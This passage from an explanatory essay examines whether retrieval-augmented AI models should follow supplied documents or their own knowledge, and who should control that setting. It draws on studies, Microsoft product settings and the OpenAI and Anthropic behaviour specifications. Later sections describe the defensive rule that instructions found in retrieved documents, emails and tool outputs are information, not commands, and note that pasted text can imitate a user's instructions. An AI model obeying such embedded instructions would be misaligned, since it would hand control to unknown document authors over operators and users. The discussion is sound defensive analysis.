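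| Natural Questions | Follows relevant text | Keeps own answer when text is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, with fine-tuning adapted from Li and colleagues | 74.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 7B, with extra steps to check relevance and faithfulness | 59.1% | 73.3% |

Hagström and colleagues conclude that a good method must handle every kind of passage, since nobody can predict which kind a search will return. That is a strong objection to using one setting for a whole deployment, but the table also shows how much choosing a setting for each question could help. Two-thirds of the Natural Questions passages were relevant, so the first system averages 64.9% and the second 63.9%. Sending every question to the better system for its passage would average 73.9%. Choosing correctly for 53% of questions would be enough to match the first system, because a wrong choice here lowers the chance of success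 by only 15 to 27 points.

On DRUID, one system scored 94.1% with irrelevant passages, but only about 17 of the 4,302 test cases had such passages. That score is 16 successes out of 17, and 17 cases are too few to recommend a method for fact-checking.

### Two modes with nearly the same score

Hovagimian (2026), in *Evolve*, compared two positions of a setting. Evolve gives a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters, a growing store of encyclopedia-like articles written by a larger model. The operator chooses one of two modes for the whole deployment. In suppress mode, the small model may state only what the articles support. In augment mode, it may fill gaps from its own knowledge. For each test question, both modes received the same articles, and only the final instruction differed.

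| Accuracy, starting with an empty store | Model alone | Suppress | Augment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist and general questions | 33.0% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions | 20.4% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA | 30.4% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.4% |

On the first three sets, the modes' scores differed by no more than two points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Hovagimian concludes that operators should choose a mode for reasons other than accuracy, and recommends suppress mode where they need to trace every claim to an article.

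This is weak evidence against settings in general. The small model could answer few of the questions on its own, so it had little to add to the articles, and augment mode still told it to defer to them when they contradicted its own knowledge. Both modes therefore favored the text when the two conflicted. The modes could differ more on MMLU, because the model could answer most of those questions without the articles. After a first pass had filled the store, suppress mode scored 65.2% and augment mode 68.8%. The model did better than either without the articles.

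Evolve's setting is meant for a whole deployment, but it still needed a rule for individual requests. Before either mode applies, the small model sorts each request, and coding questions and casual conversation are answered without articles. Hovagimian added the exception for coding after finding that the articles made the model's code worse.

### What accuracy leaves out

An operator may accept a few points less accuracy for the predictability of a fixed rule. With a setting, an employee can't predict a reply from the refund page alone, because the reply also depends on which option is selected at the time. If a passenger later disputes an answer, the airline needs a record of both the page and the selected option to work out why the model gave that answer.

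Text-only replies are easier to audit, but a citation doesn't make a reply correct. In 36 of Evolve's 250 specialist and general questions, the small model answered incorrectly in suppress mode even though the article contained the right fact. In one case it replied that the United States had given the Statue of Liberty to France. An auditor would have to open the article to catch this error.

An operator that offers a two-way setting also has to test both positions whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the documents. A service with three independent two-way settings has eight combinations. The less-used position will probably receive less testing and fewer complaints, so its faults can last longer.

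People may also forget to change a setting back. Suppose an employee finds an error in the refund page, switches the service to the model's own knowledge while a colleague fixes it, and never switches back. Passengers then get the old 30-day limit, although the corrected page gives 14 days. The replies look normal, so nobody has a reason to check them against the page. A fixed rule of following the page would have repeated the original error only until the colleague corrected it.

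### A default that people can override

A compromise is to follow the text unless someone asks for the model's own knowledge. People then don't have to judge every conflict, and they can leave the default alone when they have no view. If they override it in a share $x$ of conflicts, the model's own answer is right in a share $r$ of those, and the model obeys with probability $o$, the change in the score is

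$$x\,o\,(2r - 1)$$

The gain is positive whenever people are right in more than half of their overrides. If they override one conflict in ten, are right in 80% of those cases, and the model follows the override 85% of the time, the score rises from 70% to about 75%. That is less than the 8-point gain in the first example, but it is much easier to achieve because people need to recognise only some of the cases where the text is the wrong source. The newspaper reader who asks for criticisms can do that easily, but a passenger who doubts the refund page may not be able to.

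The default should match the most common need on that service, because it will apply to most conflicts. For a help service, the default should probably be to follow the supplied text. For a general assistant reading web pages, it might be a sceptical mode or giving both answers.

The override also needs a limit on how long it lasts. In the example, each good use adds about 0.51 correct answers on average. If the person forgets to switch back, each later conflict of the kind where the text is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.34, so two of these lose more than the override gained. An override that ends after one reply avoids this, although the newspaper reader would have to ask for it again with each new criticism.

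## Who holds the setting now, and who should

According to its documentation, Microsoft gives operators most of the control over the source of an answer. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent can switch off "Use general knowledge". Microsoft's training unit *Add knowledge to an agent* recommends doing this when the agent must answer only from information the builder supplied.

Azure OpenAI On Your Data, which connects OpenAI's models to a company's files, has a parameter called `inScope` for the same purpose. It is on by default, which Microsoft says makes the model attempt "to only rely on your documents". If it is turned off, the model also uses its own knowledge. Microsoft is retiring the service, which runs only on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and will stop working when the GPT-4.1 models retire.

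A business can also build a declarative agent, a custom version of Microsoft 365 Copilot defined in a configuration file. The file has an option called `discourage_model_knowledge`, which Microsoft leaves off by default, the opposite of its default in the Azure product. If an airline built a help service with each product and kept the defaults, the Azure version would be set to keep to the policy pages, while the declarative agent could add what the model learned about other airlines in training.

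Agent Builder, a simpler tool for making declarative agents, has a switch labelled "Only use specified sources", which is also off by default, according to Microsoft's *New declarative agent control to prioritize agent knowledge sources*. Microsoft explains that Agent Builder can't block general knowledge, so even with the switch on, the agent still translates phrases and does sums without consulting the builder's files. When a question requires looking something up, the agent should use only those files, and reply that it can't find the information if they don't contain it. Most builders probably want this, since a policy page won't contain the answer to 1 + 1, but a builder who reads only the label may believe that the switch blocks all general knowledge.

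### Users choose what the model searches

Users of Microsoft's products have their own settings, but these control which sources are searched. In Copilot Chat, the chat assistant in Microsoft 365, users can turn sources such as work messages on or off from a menu before sending a prompt. An administrator at the user's company decides whether web search is available, and Microsoft notes that the menu's "Turn off all" button leaves web search on. Topedia's *Source control for the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a similar menu for an agent that writes research reports. Users can now choose sources such as the web, emails and meetings, which the agent used to select automatically.

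| Setting | Who can change it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| "Use general knowledge" in Copilot Studio | The agent's builder | The model's own knowledge |
| `inScope` in Azure OpenAI On Your Data | The operator | The model's own knowledge |
| `discourage_model_knowledge` in declarative agents | The agent's builder | The model's own knowledge |
| "Only use specified sources" in Agent Builder | The agent's builder | The model's own knowledge, for look-up questions |
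| "Web Search" in Copilot Studio | The agent's builder | What the agent searches |
| Web search in Copilot Chat | The administrator | What the model searches |
| Data sources menu in Copilot Chat | The user | What the model searches |

A search setting determines which documents reach the prompt, but not what the model does when one of them contradicts what it learned in training. A user can turn off every source, leaving the model with only its own knowledge, but has no setting to stop it from using that knowledge. Microsoft (2025) planned an option that would have limited Copilot Chat's replies to content from sources the user selected, but cancelled it in September 2026.

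OpenAI's healthcare configurations are also search settings. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI released them on 24 November 2026 to let operators' applications search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite the results. The model still retains what it learned about medicine in training.

None of the settings in the table tells a model to prefer its own knowledge over a document. The choice is between the documents alone and the documents plus general knowledge. Microsoft describes `inScope` as a way to handle questions that are unrelated to the documents, or that the documents answer only in part. These are gaps, and a setting designed for gaps leaves it unclear which source should win a contradiction. Someone who wants the model to ignore a supplied article has to say so in the prompt, as Minder and colleagues did in their experiments.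 (The search settings have had faults too. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node "Search only selected sources" still uses unselected sources*, reported one in Copilot Studio.)

### What each party can say for itself

The operator has a claim to the setting because it is responsible for the supplied text and the answers. The airline writes the refund policy, corrects it, and deals with the passenger who relied on a wrong answer. It also knows better than the model or the passenger how often its pages are right. If passengers could switch the help service to the model's own knowledge, the service might promise 30 days in the airline's name when the airline had published 14.

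But the airline may also gain when passengers learn less. Suppose the law gives passengers a right to a refund that the policy page leaves out. A text-only setting omits that right from every reply without anyone writing anything false. Operators can respond that they are entitled to offer a narrow product, just as a printed leaflet about the policy needn't explain consumer law. That is fair as long as the replies claim no more than the leaflet would. If a passenger asks "Am I entitled to anything else?", the model can honestly answer "The policy doesn't mention anything else" but not "No".

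The user knows what the answer is for and is the one harmed if it is false. Two passengers may both type "Can I get a refund after 17 days?" when one wants to know the airline's policy and the other wants to know what the airline owes them. The operator has to choose a setting before either asks.

But users often can't tell which source is right, and they may choose the one that suits them. A passenger on day 17 has reason to prefer an answer based on a 30-day limit over the airline's 14-day policy. This is a good reason not to let users replace the operator's answer, but only a weak reason to stop them from seeing a second one. The service could give the 14-day policy and, if the passenger asks, add what the model learned elsewhere, labelled as not the airline's policy.

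The developer knows neither the airline's documents nor the passenger's purpose, but it trains the model, so it can build in behaviour that holds across every product that uses the model. This makes it well placed to set rules that protect operators and users from each other, because each has a motive to remove the rules that protect the other. An airline that wants its model to deny a passenger's legal right, for example, should not write the rule against doing so.

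The same reach makes a developer's bad choices more harmful. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, describe a small model that their company trained to follow a reasoning procedure, which includes putting the supplied text above the model's own knowledge even when the text contradicts established facts. That suits the document-based questions on which they tested the model, but a health service that adopted it would inherit the same priority. Operators and users can't vote on such decisions. Developers can reduce the problem by setting few limits and publishing them, so that other people can at least see them and object.

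### An outdated manual, a dangerous leaflet and an invented France

Suppose a company's repair manual lists the torque for a bolt as 40 newton metres. The manufacturer has since lowered the figure to 30, but nobody has updated the manual. A technician asks the company's assistant for the figure. The assistant is set to answer only from the manual, so it replies "40".

Giving the technician a switch would not reliably help. The model can give the new figure only if it appeared in the training data, and it may give one that is older than the manual's. The operator has the better claim to the setting, because correcting the manual corrects the answer for every technician. But the operator first has to find out about the error, and answers under a text-only setting will never reveal it. The company could also ask the model the same questions without the manual and send any answers that contradict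 the manual to the employee who maintains it. If the manual is right in 19 conflicts out of 20, most alerts will be false alarms. This is tolerable because many alerts will concern the same page, and the employee has to check each page only once. In the meantime, the reply should show the technician the manual's date.

Suppose a health service's leaflet misprints the maximum adult dose of paracetamol as 14 grams a day, when the usual limit is 4. The operator normally has good reason to restrict the model to leaflets that its clinicians have reviewed. But here the clinicians missed the error and the patient trusts the leaflet, so neither the operator nor the patient has any reason to change the setting. Only a limit built in beforehand can help, and the developer is the natural party to build it. The limit could require the model to warn about dangerous instructions whichever source it is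 set to follow.

The model may be the one that is wrong, of course, and doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from general limits. But a needless warning costs much less than an overdose. Let $p$ be the probability that the text is dangerously wrong, $H$ the harm of passing it on without a warning, and $C$ the cost of a needless warning. If a warning prevents the harm, the model should give one when

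$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If following a wrong leaflet would do 500 times as much harm as a needless warning, the model should warn the patient whenever the chance that the leaflet is wrong exceeds about 0.2%. A model that is 99% sure the leaflet is right should therefore still give the warning. If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a refund deadline, the threshold is 50%. The calculation supports an overriding rule for a few dangerous subjects but gives little support to one that covers every disagreement.

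It also supports a warning more than a silent correction. A proofreader who asks what the leaflet states needs to see "14 grams".

The easiest case is a novelist who gives a general assistant notes about an invented France whose capital is Lyon, and asks for a scene set in the capital. The novelist knows the notes are false, and nobody will rely on them as fact. A model that puts the scene in Paris, or stops to correct the geography, has failed, so the user should be able to overrule a sceptical default. The operator still has to choose the default, because a writing tool can reasonably assume that notes contain invented facts and a general assistant can't.

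A strict text-only setting would fail the novelist too, because the scene needs food, weather and streets that aren't in the notes. The novelist wants the model to follow the notes where they apply and use its own knowledge for everything else, which is close to the order of priority that Li and colleagues trained models to follow. The notes should take priority only within the fiction. If the novelist asks whether a remedy in the story would really work, the model should not rely on the invented facts.

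These cases favour dividing control, with the developer fixing a few limits, the operator choosing a default and deciding which alternatives to offer, and the user picking among them. The repair company might offer no alternatives, and the writing tool might offer all of them. Microsoft already uses this arrangement for other choices. In a declarative agent, the builder sets whether replies are quick or more carefully reasoned by default, and users can always override this. The builder can also let users switch off searches of the web or of Teams messages, but can't give them control of the model-knowledge option, because the mechanism covers only the agent's listed capabilities.

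### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec has OpenAI set the boundaries, developers (OpenAI's word for operators) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two instructions conflict, their authority levels determine which one applies.

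The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from the previous version of the spec. Users can still explicitly override OpenAI's user-level principles, and even implicit signs of what someone wants can override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

These rules concern instructions in general, so applying them to source settings is an inference. If the airline tells the model to use only its policy pages, that instruction should outrank a passenger's request for the model's own knowledge, but if the airline gives no instruction, the passenger's request should stand. Mowshowitz also takes the Spec to mean that the model should warn people about a mistake without substituting its judgment for theirs. So if a user insists on an answer from a doubtful document, the model should give a warning and then the answer.

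The October revision added guidance on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) considers this the most interesting part for teams that build on OpenAI's models. The guidance treats such material mainly as evidence of what a person wants. If the assistant remembers that a user writes novels, for example, it might take that as a reason to respect invented facts. But such evidence should not override the details of a request, so a novelist who asks for the real capital of France should get "Paris". KIberblick also notes that the Spec describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully match.

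Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), also distinguishes between Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to follow an operator's restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Operators can widen or narrow what users may change, but they can't turn Claude against those users. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

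By inference, a text-only setting for a refund service is a legitimate restriction, but the operator can't use it to make Claude tell a passenger that no other rights exist. The rule about safety information is relevant to the misprinted leaflet, but Anthropic probably wrote it with emergencies in mind, so it is less clear that the rule covers an ordinary question about a dose.

Both companies want their models to be honest with users. OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. Anthropic holds Claude to a high standard of honesty but doesn't count an answer as a lie if it stays within a framework that is clear from the context. So Claude can say the capital is Lyon when writing for the novelist, or report that a forged document puts Paris in England.

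The two documents differ in how much they leave to the model. Anthropic mostly wants Claude to weigh considerations and reach an overall judgment, while Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as built on principles and rules of action. An operator who wants a setting to behave identically every time may find the Model Spec's approach easier to predict, at least in theory. Testing would be needed to show whether the models differ in the same way.

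### Why the document should not hold the control

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a document the authority to issue instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the 2024 version under which the model must treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information, not commands. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* sets out the order of authority from February 2025, in which untrusted text comes last, below even the guidelines. That order has hardly changed since, so the rule very probably still holds. Anthropic has the same rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not simply carry them out.

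A supplied document should not control the source setting, because the setting determines how far the model trusts that document. Its author may have no connection with the operator or the user, and a search system may retrieve it without anyone having read it. People can also write text to influence which source a model follows, and Shih and colleagues found that even a confident tone has some effect.

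An operator can still give authority to a document it controls. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed this kind of delegation, so an airline could tell the model to obey notes in its policy pages about which version of the policy is in force. The airline has then made that decision and can reverse it.

The ranking of authority in these rules can settle who chooses the source, but not what a model should do when it has no instruction about sources and the supplied text conflicts with its own knowledge. A model that follows the rules will disregard the instruction "Answer only from this page" when it comes from a retrieved page. If the same page contains the claim "Paris is in England", the rules have the model treat it as information, but another rule is needed to settle whether the model should accept it.

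If the document shouldn't hold the control, the setting belongs somewhere that the document's text can't reach or imitate.

| Where the setting is | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The operator | The model may not follow it |
| User message | The user | Pasted text in the same message can resemble it |
| Parameter that a program turns into prompt text | Whoever has access to the parameter | The model may not follow it |
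| Parameter that acts outside the prompt, such as a dial | Whoever the developer or host allows | Someone has to calibrate it for each model |

The model receives the operator's standing instructions in a system message along with the conversation. Microsoft suggests repeating a critical rule there, such as one to answer only from the supplied text, but warns that the system message is "only guidance". In one exchange on Microsoft's community site, staff recommended a written rule against using general knowledge, and a customer replied that the agent did not follow it (Microsoft, 2025).

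A parameter may work in much the same way as an instruction written in the prompt, though it looks firmer. Microsoft lists `discourage_model_knowledge` among settings that inject special instructions into the prompt. Microsoft also says the agent doesn't use model knowledge when the option is on, but "discourage" is probably more accurate. Such a parameter does improve security, because users and documents can't edit it, but it doesn't make the model more likely to follow the instruction.

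The operator's default belongs in a parameter or in the system message. A button is the safest way for users to choose, because a program can check that the operator allows the selected option and pass it to the model separately from any pasted text. Users will still type requests such as "use your own knowledge", and these are legitimate instructions. The model has to distinguish them from the same words in a pasted article, which is easier if the product clearly marks where the article begins and ends.

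### Whether users should know which setting is active

A user who pressed the button knows what they chose, though they may later forget. A passenger who opens the airline's help service can't tell, even from the replies, that the airline restricted it to the policy pages. Copilot Chat lists the sources behind each reply, which helps readers check it, but a reply that cites the refund page looks the same whether or not the model was allowed to contradict that page.

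The strongest reason for telling the passenger is that a model following a text-only setting can't add later that the law may be more generous, so a notice has to say that there may be more to know. Anthropic's rule that users should learn what Claude can't help with supports such a notice. So does a Model Spec section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists among the August changes. Neither rule mentions source settings, so this too is an inference.

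Operators who want to keep their instructions confidential can still show a notice that names the source without revealing the wording of the prompt. It could read, "This assistant is set to answer from our refund policy, last updated on 3 March. You may have other rights that it doesn't mention." Builders of declarative agents can already add a disclaimer of up to 500 characters that appears at the start of each conversation. Many people will skip it, so a short label beside each answer would probably work better.

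An operator should tell users how the model is set, for example "Set to answer from our policy", without promising that every answer will follow the setting. "All answers come from our policy" becomes false the first time the model fills a gap from its own knowledge, and it gives users less reason to check.

Copilot Studio's "official" label carries more risk. A builder can apply it to a knowledge source that has been through strict verification, and replies based on that source then begin with a visible sign. Microsoft says people can use such sources without checking. The outdated repair manual and the misprinted leaflet could have earned this label when their owners first approved them. The sign would then discourage the technician and the patient from making a check that could have caught the error. Showing the date of the last review beside the sign would give them a reason to check.
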